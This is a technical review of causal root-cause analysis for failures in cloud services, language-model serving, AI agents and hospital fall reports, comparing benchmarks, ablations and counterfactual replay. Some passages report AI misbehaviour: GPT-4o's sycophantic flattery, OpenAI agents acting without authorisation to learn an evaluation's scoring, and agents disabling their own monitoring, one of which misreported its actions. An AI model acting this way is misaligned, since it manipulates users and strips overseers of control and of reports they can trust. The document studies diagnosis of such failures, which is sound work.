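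For those two results, Rahman and colleagues assumed a causal graph instead of learning one with a discovery algorithm. In their graph, every recorded service acts on the service under test, and one hidden cause affects them all. This is probably wrong in some details for any real application, and the guarantee applies only if the graph is correct. Treating the failure as an intervention and allowing for hidden causes therefore contributed to the best causal result on these two applications, but learning a causal graph from telemetry did not.

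## Failures of language-model services

None of the applications in those tests ran a language model. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried 23 existing root-cause ranking methods on a small chat service that runs one.

The service ran four copies of one model, Falcon-H1-7B-Instruct, each on its own GPU. Three copies ran in worker programs, and the fourth ran in a head program that also helped distribute the work. A gateway received five chat requests a second and passed each to one of the copies. A sixth program managed the cluster, so each method had six programs to rank as possible causes.

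The researchers injected four kinds of fault into the workers. They overloaded a worker's processor with 16 busy threads, used up an extra 8 of its 16 gigabytes of memory, delayed its incoming network traffic by a second, or halved its GPU's power limit. They repeated each fault ten times in each of the three workers, for a total of 120 failures. Each fault lasted a minute. The methods received telemetry from that minute and the five minutes before it, along with the fault's exact start time.

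The table gives each method's top-1 accuracy:

| Method | Processor | Memory | Network | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| CIRCA | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| RCD | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| BARO | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| PC with PageRank | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| TraceRCA | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MicroRank | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

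NSigma, which uses no causal graph, was right in 70% of the 120 cases, and CIRCA was right in about half. Each score is based on only 30 failures, and random choice scored between 0.10 and 0.30 when it should average 0.17, so a difference of 0.1 between two methods is very weak evidence that one is better.

Scheinert and colleagues conclude that methods combining metrics with logs and traces were the most accurate, but their scores don't really support this. The combined version of BARO had the same top-1 accuracy as plain BARO on three faults and lower accuracy on the fourth. The other combined method, PDiagnose, usually ranked the right worker in its top three but essentially never first.

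Learned graphs again added little. PC, FCI and LiNGAM have identical scores in every column when a random walk ranks the suspects, probably because the experiment used RCAEval's code, whose random walk ignores the graph. All three methods have a top-1 accuracy of 0.33 on every fault. That is twice the chance rate for six suspects, but the faults occurred in only three workers, and always choosing the same one of those three would also score 0.33.

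### A poor fit for request chains

MicroRank and TraceRCA use traces, which record each request's path through the system and the time it spent at each stop. On a booking site with 64 services, slow and fast requests take different paths, and comparing them narrows down the possible causes. In the language-model service, every request goes through the gateway to a single copy of the model, and nearly all the relevant activity happens inside that copy. The delays appear at the gateway, where requests queue, so the trace-based methods regularly attributed the failures to the gateway.

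MicroRank never ranked the true cause in its top three. Its Avg@5 score was 0.20 for every fault, while a random ordering of six possible causes would average 0.50. TraceRCA was right in one of 120 failures. It often filtered out the faulty worker before ranking.

Batching makes traces even less informative. To keep a GPU busy, the program that runs the model processes many requests together, so a request can be slow because of other requests in its batch. Its own trace doesn't show this. Batching also means that requests are not independent, although the usual statistical tests assume independence.

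The copies of the model also affect one another. The memory fault often killed the affected copy, so its memory use fell instead of rising. Its traffic moved to the remaining copies, and the total prompt tokens (word fragments) processed per second rose. Any copy can pass its load to any other, so the causal arrows between copies run in both directions. A causal graph could represent this loop only with a separate variable for each copy at each moment.

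Some of the measurements were also misleading or missing. One standard metric, the time until the first word of a reply appears, stayed normal while a worker was restarting, probably because the software counts only requests already running and ignores those in the queue. Cutting the GPU's power slowed replies but did not change GPU utilization or memory, and no method exceeded 0.37 on this fault. Scheinert and colleagues had deliberately supplied only general measurements, leaving out specialized ones such as the speed of text generation. A column for each GPU's power draw would probably have made the power fault easy to find.

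### Incidents in production

The experiment left out bugs and wrong settings, which cause many real failures. Microsoft's incident database includes them. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents that the company's generative AI services had between June 2020 and February 2024, and an equal number from its other services for comparison. They then read a smaller set of severe incidents by hand and assigned each to one of five root causes. (Company policy prevented them from publishing exact counts.)

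| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty GPUs produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers run too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | An upload check lets malformed training data through |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% | A badly formed query overloads the processors |
| Operating errors | 12.7% | An operator uses expired credentials |

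These percentages cover only incidents whose records had a detailed root-cause analysis, so they leave out failures that were never explained. The table also lists only the most prominent cause of each incident, which hides any contributing factors.

The repairs offer only a partial check on these labels. Code bugs account for 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. They improvised a fix in 22.4% and rolled back a recent change in 15.2%. If a rollback ends a failure, something in the change probably mattered, but the 19.7% of incidents that ended on their own provide no such evidence.

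A newer Microsoft study shows how arbitrary root-cause labels can be. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. They attributed about 60% to the inference engine, the program that runs the model, mostly because it timed out or ran out of resources. When an incident had several contributing factors, they chose the factor mentioned first in the written summary. Two engineers following this rule will usually agree, but the label then depends partly on how someone wrote the summary, and a causal discovery algorithm would treat it as a fact about the failure.

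### When the machines look healthy

People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues collected, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other services. Part of the gap may be due to how new the generative AI services were, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Their monitoring was also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per hundred monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 for the other services.

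Newness is only part of the explanation. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned a reply without any error, but the reply was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often had to report these failures. A monitor that checks only processor load, response times and error codes can't detect them.

Monitors did better in the newer study, catching 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. But the two studies cover different services, and all 156 incidents in the newer one came with an error code, so the result isn't evidence that monitors had become better at noticing bad answers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites the 38.3% figure to argue that automated detection can't be enough. It adds that providers may never detect some diffuse harms unless the people affected report them.

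*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in language-model services, calls failures of this kind silent. A service may drop earlier turns of a conversation or substitute a cheaper model and still pass every health check. Loud failures set off alarms, so engineers find and fix them, and these failures dominate the records. This selection can create false associations. Suppose slow replies enter an incident file through monitors and wrong answers enter through complaints. Incidents in the file will then tend to show one problem without the other, as with the two coins, even if slowness and wrong answers are unrelated across all the service's traffic.

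Engineers can still diagnose many silent failures, but they do it by experiment. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved cases in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. In one case, vLLM restricted every layer of Google's Gemma 3 model to nearby text, when only some layers should have been restricted. The model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell by nearly 30% with no error message, and developers misdiagnosed the problem for months. Developers switched settings on and off in over 60% of the 70 cases, and in about half they compared the output with that of another program running the same model.

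Gu and colleagues automated the second of these approaches. Their system, Ekka, gives the same prompt to the suspect program and to a trusted reference program, then compares the numbers that each component of the model produces. Small differences are normal because both programs round their numbers, so Ekka calculates

$$R=\frac{\lVert x_T-y_R\rVert}{\lVert x_R-y_R\rVert+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $x_T$ and $x_R$ are the component's outputs in the suspect and reference programs, $y_R$ is the reference output at full precision, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio measures how many times larger the suspect program's error is than ordinary rounding error. It stayed below 1.5 for almost all correct components and ranged from about 3 to over 1,000 for faulty ones. Ekka identifies the first component after which the ratio stays high.

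On 17 real bugs, Ekka's first attempt had the right component among its three suspects 80% of the time. It doesn't have to learn a causal graph, because it can record the order in which the components run. Confounding is not much of a problem either, since the failing program and the reference program get the same model and prompt. However, the method needs a correct reference program and a failure that engineers can reproduce. It is less suitable for timing bugs or hardware corruption, so it probably wouldn't help with the faulty GPUs in Microsoft's records.

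### Several changes in one release

A reference is harder to find when developers have changed the model itself. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

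OpenAI's first explanation, which a user quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes released together, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI suspected that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but said only that each change "may have played a part". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

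Could conversation records have settled it? Suppose the release had contained only two changes, the ratings reward and memory, and that the share of sycophantic replies rose from 10% to 30%. (These numbers are invented.) At least four explanations are possible, and they predict the following shares:

| Version of the model | Ratings reward is the cause | Memory is the cause | Only both together | Either one is enough |
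|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change (old release) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both changes (new release) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ratings reward only | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Memory only | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

The records cover only the first two versions, for which all four explanations predict the same thing. To see this algebraically, let F be 1 if a version has the ratings reward and 0 if not, and let M do the same for memory. The share of sycophantic replies is

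$$s=b_0+b_1F+b_2M+b_3FM.$$

If the changes always occur together, F, M and FM are all equal, and the equation becomes

$$s=b_0+(b_1+b_2+b_3)F.$$

The three effects add up to 20 percentage points, and every way of dividing those points among them fits the data equally well. A billion more conversations would only make the estimate of the total more precise. No observational method can separate the effects of the changes without an extra assumption about how the changes work.

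The PC algorithm would produce a graph here that wrongly implies neither change affected sycophancy. Among conversations with the same value for memory, the ratings reward never varies, so PC treats it as independent of sycophancy and deletes the line between them. It then deletes the line between memory and sycophancy for the same reason.

Engineers can supply the missing rows with an ablation, in which they remove one change from the full release, leave everything else as it was, and measure again. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, but removing them one at a time takes only ten extra versions. This method can miss a cause if either of two changes is enough to produce the failure, as with the two children throwing rocks at a window. Adding each change by itself to the old release, which takes another ten versions, would reveal such a case.

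Ablations take a lot of compute when the changes affect training, because each version needs its own training run. Two runs can also differ by chance. But OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, so it may already have had some of the single-change versions. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so it lacked a measurement of the outcome. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report running an ablation after the failure.

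A staged rollout, in which a company releases an update to a few users first, limits the damage but doesn't necessarily reveal which change caused a failure. OpenAI had tried the whole update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. To separate the effects of two changes, it would have to randomly assign users to four groups that receive the first change, the second, both or neither. Introducing one change each week would separate the effects less reliably, because users' requests may also differ from week to week.

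The rollback couldn't separate the effects of the changes either, because it reversed them all at once. An improvement afterwards would implicate the update but wouldn't show which change was responsible.

### Overlapping changes on different dates

Changes that overlap only partly are easier to tell apart. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes:

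- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, because some users were facing very long waits.
- A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear it once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software went on clearing it at every turn.
- A new instruction told the model to keep its text short, with at most 25 words between one action and the next.

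They were active at different times, as the table shows. Days on which Anthropic introduced or reversed a change count towards the later period.

| Period in 2026 | Lower effort | Deleted reasoning | Short replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | yes | no | no |
| March 26 to April 6 | yes | yes | no |
| April 7 to 9 | no | yes | no |
| April 10 to 15 | no | no | no |
| April 16 to 19 | no | no | yes |

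Each change was active without the others for at least a few days. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, so an analyst could also compare these with other sessions from the same period. With a reliable measure of answer quality for every session, the analyst could have estimated the three effects from the records, though with some risk of confounding. For example, users could choose a higher effort setting, and those who did may have had harder tasks.

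Anthropic had no such measure. At first it found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The engineers identified each change in a different way.

Anthropic lowered the effort setting deliberately, after internal tests showed a slight loss of intelligence but much shorter waits. Users began to complain soon after the change, and Anthropic reversed it when more customers objected.

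The bug that deleted the model's reasoning took over a week to find and confirm. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so data from those sessions would have suggested that the bug was harmless. The bug explained why the model seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes it also explains complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly, because each request after the deletion had to reprocess text that the system would normally have stored. A mechanism that explains a second, apparently unrelated symptom is stronger evidence of a cause than a match in dates.

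To test the effect of the instruction about short replies, the engineers ran an ablation, removing lines from the model's standing instructions. They used a broader set of evaluations than before the release, when weeks of testing had found nothing wrong. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is fairly weak evidence, since a few small drops are likely by chance when engineers run many evaluations, and the post gives no margin of error. Anthropic also says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, and removing a single line can't fully separate their effects.

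Anthropic now plans to test every change to these instructions on each model, continue the ablations, and release changes gradually if they might make the model less intelligent. It also tested whether an automated code review, which needed no incident data, could have caught the deletion bug before release. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

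## Failed runs of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps. It might search the web, run code or send an email, and it reads the result of each step before choosing the next. Developers usually log every step, so when a run fails they have a long record of a single failure. Failure attribution means finding the step that caused the failure and, when several agents share the work, the agent that took it.

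A log of 60 steps is only one case, which is too few for any of the discovery algorithms. Most researchers therefore have people or language models read the log and decide what caused the failure. Fewer change one step and run the agent again.

### Reading the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions. Later work usually starts from it. For 126 of the attempts, an algorithm assembled a separate team of agents for each question, and these runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and last up to 130 steps.

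The benchmark asks for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let τ be the failed run and Z its outcome, 1 for failure and 0 for success. If $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected, then the decisive error is the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which

$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

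Nobody ran the experiment that this definition describes. Instead, three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and judging which correction would have made each run succeed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The definition also assumes that the actions after the correction are right, so it doesn't establish what the agents would actually have done next.

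Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent in about half of the runs, but it named the exact step no more often than random choice would. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, it named the right step slightly more often and the right agent less often. The methods were often wrong about individual runs, but in aggregate every one of them correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often.

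Two newer methods draw a causal graph first. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, had a language model divide each log into subtasks and record which steps supplied information to which. Their method, CHIEF, works backwards from the failure, and discards a suspect if its error came from further upstream or if the agents later corrected it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a similar graph in a method called EMFA, which also looks for loops where agents repeat themselves without making progress. The table shows how often each method was right without access to the correct answer to the original question:

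| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| CHIEF | 69% | 46% | 72% | 29% |
| EMFA | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |

CHIEF's figures here come from Liao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report that CHIEF scores 52% for the step on assembled teams, so it isn't clear which method is ahead there. On Magentic-One, EMFA leads in the step column by two runs out of 58.

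The graph does seem to help. When Liao and colleagues had a language model pick suspects directly and left the rest of EMFA unchanged, step accuracy fell from 33% to 19% on Magentic-One and from 50% to 29% on the assembled teams. That is a larger benefit than learned graphs gave in the cloud tests. But a language model draws these graphs by reading the text of one run, which is very different from inferring arrows from independence tests. Both methods finish with what their developers call a counterfactual check, in which the model again judges, this time whether a repair would have worked, without running anything.

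### What the labels measure

These scores measure agreement with human labels, and the labels depend on the definition of a decisive error. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Under Who&When's definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because correcting its step would have saved the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns the error to the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. Both answers are reasonable, but a method that gives one will be marked wrong under the other definition.

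Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with logs that include each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Annotators working independently agreed moderately well on which agent and step were responsible for each failure, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model that could search the full logs found the right step in 30% of failures, but in only 17% without the inputs and the descriptions of the system. Who&When's logs contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably.

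Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop. For each failed run, they looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct result. They found such a change in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. The agent could have avoided these failures by acting differently at any of several steps, so by convention the failure is attributed to the step where it gave up, usually the last one.

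A rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right in 67% to 96% of failures in three of their test sets. Among failures with a verified decisive step, the same rule did about as well as chance. The share of such failures ranged from 0% to 87% depending on the agent and the task, so an accuracy score means little without it. (Who&When is less vulnerable to this problem, because always naming the last step is right for only 12% of the Magentic-One runs.)

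Researchers can avoid human labels by injecting errors, as they do with cloud services. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers of Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 failed runs, inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because some models already score close to the maximum at attributing those failures.

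Traces left by the injection may explain part of that success. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. A simple classifier that read each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of the injected errors. In one of the systems, a game-playing agent, the written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on the labels for these errors scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

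Another benchmark mixes injected and natural failures. On it, a classifier that saw only the current step was right on 66% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural errors than on the injected ones. A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on natural failures.

### Running the agent again

Counterfactual replay carries out the experiment that Who&When's definition describes. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, process product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state of the records, so success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The replay has five steps:

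1. Start from the beginning and repeat the recorded actions up to the suspect step, checking that every result matches the log exactly.
2. Replace the agent's action at that step with a different one.
3. Let the same agent continue by itself until it finishes, and do this five times from the same state.
4. Return to that state, repeat the agent's original action, and again let it continue five times.
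5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

If $s$ is the restored state, $a$ the original action and $a'$ the replacement, the result estimates

$$P(\text{success}\mid s,do(a'))-P(\text{success}\mid s,do(a)).$$

This is an intervention because the researcher, not the agent, chooses the action. The task and everything before the step are the same in both groups, so task difficulty can't confound the comparison.

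Step 4 is essential because agents sometimes succeed on a second try by chance. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures for being hard to recover from, yet repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step still led to success 27.7% of the time. A test without this comparison would count those recoveries as successful diagnoses.

Thirteen models read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points and the worst, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 32, though none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku gained another 15 points with more time to reason. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Scoring the models by how often they chose the most popular step would have changed the order considerably. GPT-6 Astra would have come first, but it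 was eighth by actual repair.

One run shows why a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the root cause. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five after the original email. Three models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order. The agent then succeeded in three of five attempts for two of these models and one of five for the third, compared with none after the original action. The two changes may both work, but rewriting the email would fix the result even if the mistake had started much earlier. A thirteenth model changed a refund at step 42, after which the agent had no successes, compared with three after the original refund.

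Five attempts per group is also very few for judging a single run. If a change had no effect, a gap as large as three successes against none, in either direction, would arise about one time in six. Averages over 62 runs are much more reliable than the result for any one of them, and an investigator with only one incident needs many more attempts.

Those attempts take a lot of computation. The failed runs had 66 steps on average, so testing every step with ten continuations would take 660 continuations. A continuation covers about half of a run on average, so explaining one failure would take the equivalent of roughly 330 complete runs. Someone also has to think of a better action for each step. In practice, a model reads the log and picks a few suspect steps, and replays can then confirm or reject only those.

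*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a version that takes less compute. It changes what the agent sees at one decision and samples only that decision. This avoids later steps that diverge for unrelated reasons, but it can't show whether the run would have succeeded.

On TraceElephant, letting a model rerun the system to test its suspected causes of failure raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%. This may understate the value of replay, because the score measures agreement with human labels, so a correct finding counts as an error when the label is wrong.

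### Restoring the same situation

A replay is informative only if the restored state behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers should measure and report whether it does. They reviewed several methods that change a run and execute the rest, including DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, and found that none reported this.

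Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a restored state can easily fail to reproduce the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. Once they restored that position too, all 24 matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Checking only whether the task succeeded would also have missed it, because the final result never changed.

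Developers may be unable to reproduce a model's random choices when it runs on another company's servers. They can still compare success rates over many attempts, as in ReplayRCA, but can't recreate the exact run that failed.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to reproduce 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. They reran the recorded code exactly, without calling a model. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68.

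Most of the extra mismatches looked harmless. In 25 cases the first difference was in a message about when a login credential would expire, and the database differed in only four runs. But an agent making decisions would read those messages and might respond to them.

Hidden differences can also affect what happens later. Two reconstructions of one AppWorld run had the same output, database and test result, but repeated logins had produced 20 different credentials in one and the same credential each time in the other. Liu and Lu then ran a program in both that logged out with the latest credential and tried to add a playlist with the first one. This worked in the reconstruction with 20 credentials. In the other, logging out had cancelled the only credential, so the application refused the request. An investigator who added a step like this to test an explanation would get opposite answers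 from two reconstructions that had both passed the checks.

These are simulations, where developers control everything outside the agent. When a real agent fails, the web pages it read may have changed before anyone investigates, and an email it sent can't be unsent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that an early mistake can affect the outcome in two ways, by changing the history the agent later reads and by changing the world. If an agent deleted the wrong file and only the history is corrected, the agent will act as if the file still exists. Measuring the total effect requires starting the replay before the deletion.

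A failed run can leave a lot of damage behind. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents try to fix several bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to continue from the code left by earlier work.

### A score for rare events

Replay measures the effect of one step, but a failure may need several unlikely events in a row. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, propose a score for how well a set of root causes explains such a chain. It asks how likely the rest of the chain would be if someone made the root causes happen:

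$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\log P(\text{all events}\mid do(\text{root causes}))}{\log P(\text{final event})}.$$

A score of 1 means the rest of the chain was certain to follow, and a score of 0 means it was still as unlikely as the final event was at the start. Scores can also be negative.

Their example has four events, each of which can happen only if the previous one does. The table uses their probabilities with invented events from a refund system:

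| Event | Probability, given the previous event |
|---|---|
| 1. A search returns an outdated refund policy | 1/1,000 |
| 2. The agent plans a refund based on it | 1 |
| 3. A checking agent approves the plan | 1/1,000 |
| 4. The payment system lets the refund through | 1/100 |

The final event has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in a hundred million. If events 1 and 3 are the root causes, only events 2 and 4 remain to be explained, and their combined probability is 1/100. The score is therefore

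$$1-\frac{\log 10^{-2}}{\log 10^{-8}}=1-\frac{2}{8}=\frac{3}{4}.$$

Events 1 and 3 would each score 3/8 alone. Event 2 adds nothing, because it was certain once the search had gone wrong. Adding event 4 to the root causes raises the score to 1, but Haghighat and Janzing prefer explanations with few root causes, and event 4, with a probability of one in a hundred, is not very surprising next to events 1 and 3.

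The score can avoid the dispute over whether to blame the agent that made a mistake or the agent that should have caught it, because it can assign blame to both in proportion to how unusual each event was. However, it assumes the causal graph is already known, and it requires probabilities that developers rarely have.

Haghighat and Janzing suggest estimating the probabilities from data collected in normal operation. In the refund system, developers would need about a million runs to expect one mistaken approval, since only about a thousand of those runs would involve an outdated policy. Failed runs alone can't be used to estimate the probabilities, because all four events happened in every one of them. Replay could take much less computation. Developers could restore the state just after event 2 and have the checking agent decide 10,000 times, which should produce about ten mistaken approvals.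 The estimate would apply only to that plan, though, and the checking agent might be better or worse with others.

They also suggest asking the person or language model that proposed an explanation to give the probabilities, then checking whether the explanation is consistent with them. This can expose a confused explanation, but a language model that says something happens once in a thousand runs is only guessing, and the choice of root causes can depend heavily on such a guess. For example, if the checking agent really approves one bad plan in ten, the score for events 1 and 3 falls to 2/3, and events 1 and 4 become the better pair with 5/6.

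### Causes outside the log

Even a complete log may not explain why an agent chose to do something. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions during an evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, studied what the agents had done and written. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than obtaining the answers.

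Investigators have to infer a motive like this from the agents' actions and stated reasons. Both motives could lead to many of the same actions, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be what drove its choice. Researchers could get stronger evidence by replaying the run in an isolated copy and telling the agents in advance how the evaluation is scored. If the agents wanted to learn the scoring, the behaviour should become much rarer. But the agents had influenced one another, so the replay would have to restore the whole group, which would be far harder than restoring one agent in a simulated shop.

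In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do things they weren't supposed to do. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), the company thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. One of the agents had given a false account of its actions, so its reports were not reliable evidence.

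If over-persistence was the cause, it probably came from training, which had finished before either log began. Replaying the incidents could show which instructions triggered the agents' behavior, but every replay would use a model with the same training. To find out where the tendency came from, OpenAI would need to repeat the training with parts of it removed.

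## Hospital bed falls and other patient-safety reports

Hospitals can't replay a patient's fall and rarely have an automatic log of it. A nurse writes an incident report afterwards, someone else may turn the report into codes, and a causal analysis has to start from those codes. People record many AI incidents in much the same way, so hospital studies are a useful test of causal discovery without telemetry.

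*Identifying contributing-factor configurations in reported bed falls* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 reports from Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing of inpatients who fell from or near their beds between 2014 and 2024. Earlier text mining of the same reports had produced a list of 22 contributing factors, such as misused bed rails, a sudden change in consciousness, and a caregiver's absence. Two researchers read each report and scored every factor 1 if the report named it as contributing to the fall and 0 if not.

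Every patient in the resulting table fell, so a graph learned from it can't contain an arrow into "fall". It can only show how the factors nurses named relate to one another.

Wang and colleagues ran a hill-climbing search with the BIC score and allowed at most three arrows into any factor. The search drew ten arrows among 13 of the factors and left the other nine unconnected. To see which arrows were stable, they repeated the search on 200 bootstrap resamples. They made each resample by drawing a report at random from the original 102 and putting it back, 102 times, so some reports appear several times and others not at all. They kept the five arrows that appeared in more than half of the resamples. Every other arrow appeared in fewer than 10%.

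Wang and colleagues call the study exploratory. They say it generates hypotheses rather than establishing causes, and that it can't identify risk factors for falling because it includes no patients who didn't fall. But they also draw practical advice from the graph, such as checking on patients just before busy periods, so the quality of the hypotheses matters.

### Rebuilding the counts

An arrow doesn't show whether one factor makes another more common or less common, or how many reports it is based on. The paper doesn't include the two-by-two tables that would show both, but its other figures are enough to reconstruct them.

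Take the arrow from "caregiver absent" to "caregiver did not assist in time". The paper reports that 71 of the 102 falls did not involve an absent caregiver, that 26 involved late assistance, and that the estimated probability of late assistance without an absent caregiver was 0.367. To avoid probabilities of exactly zero, the software had added a quarter of an imaginary report to each cell of the table. If x is the real number of late-assistance reports among the 71, then

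$$\frac{x+0.25}{71+0.5}=0.367,$$

which gives x = 26. That is all of them, so none of the 31 reports of an absent caregiver also mentioned late assistance.

The same calculation works for the other four arrows. The counts in this table are reconstructed, not published, but each is a whole number to within rounding, and together they reproduce the paper's other probabilities.

| Arrow | Share of resamples | Second factor, when the first is present | Second factor, when the first is absent |
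|---|---|---|---|
| Altered consciousness → low blood pressure from medication | 0.815 | 5 of 19 | 0 of 83 |
| Caregiver absent → late assistance | 0.745 | 0 of 31 | 26 of 71 |
| Altered consciousness → misused bed rails | 0.610 | 1 of 19 | 38 of 83 |
| Misused bed rails → poor instruction after surgery | 0.520 | 1 of 39 | 14 of 63 |
| Sedatives and a night-time toilet trip → leaving bed unassisted | 0.510 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 98 |

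Three of the five arrows in the diagram are negative associations. Nurses almost never reported altered consciousness and misused bed rails together, though a reader could easily take the arrow between them to mean that the first leads to the second.

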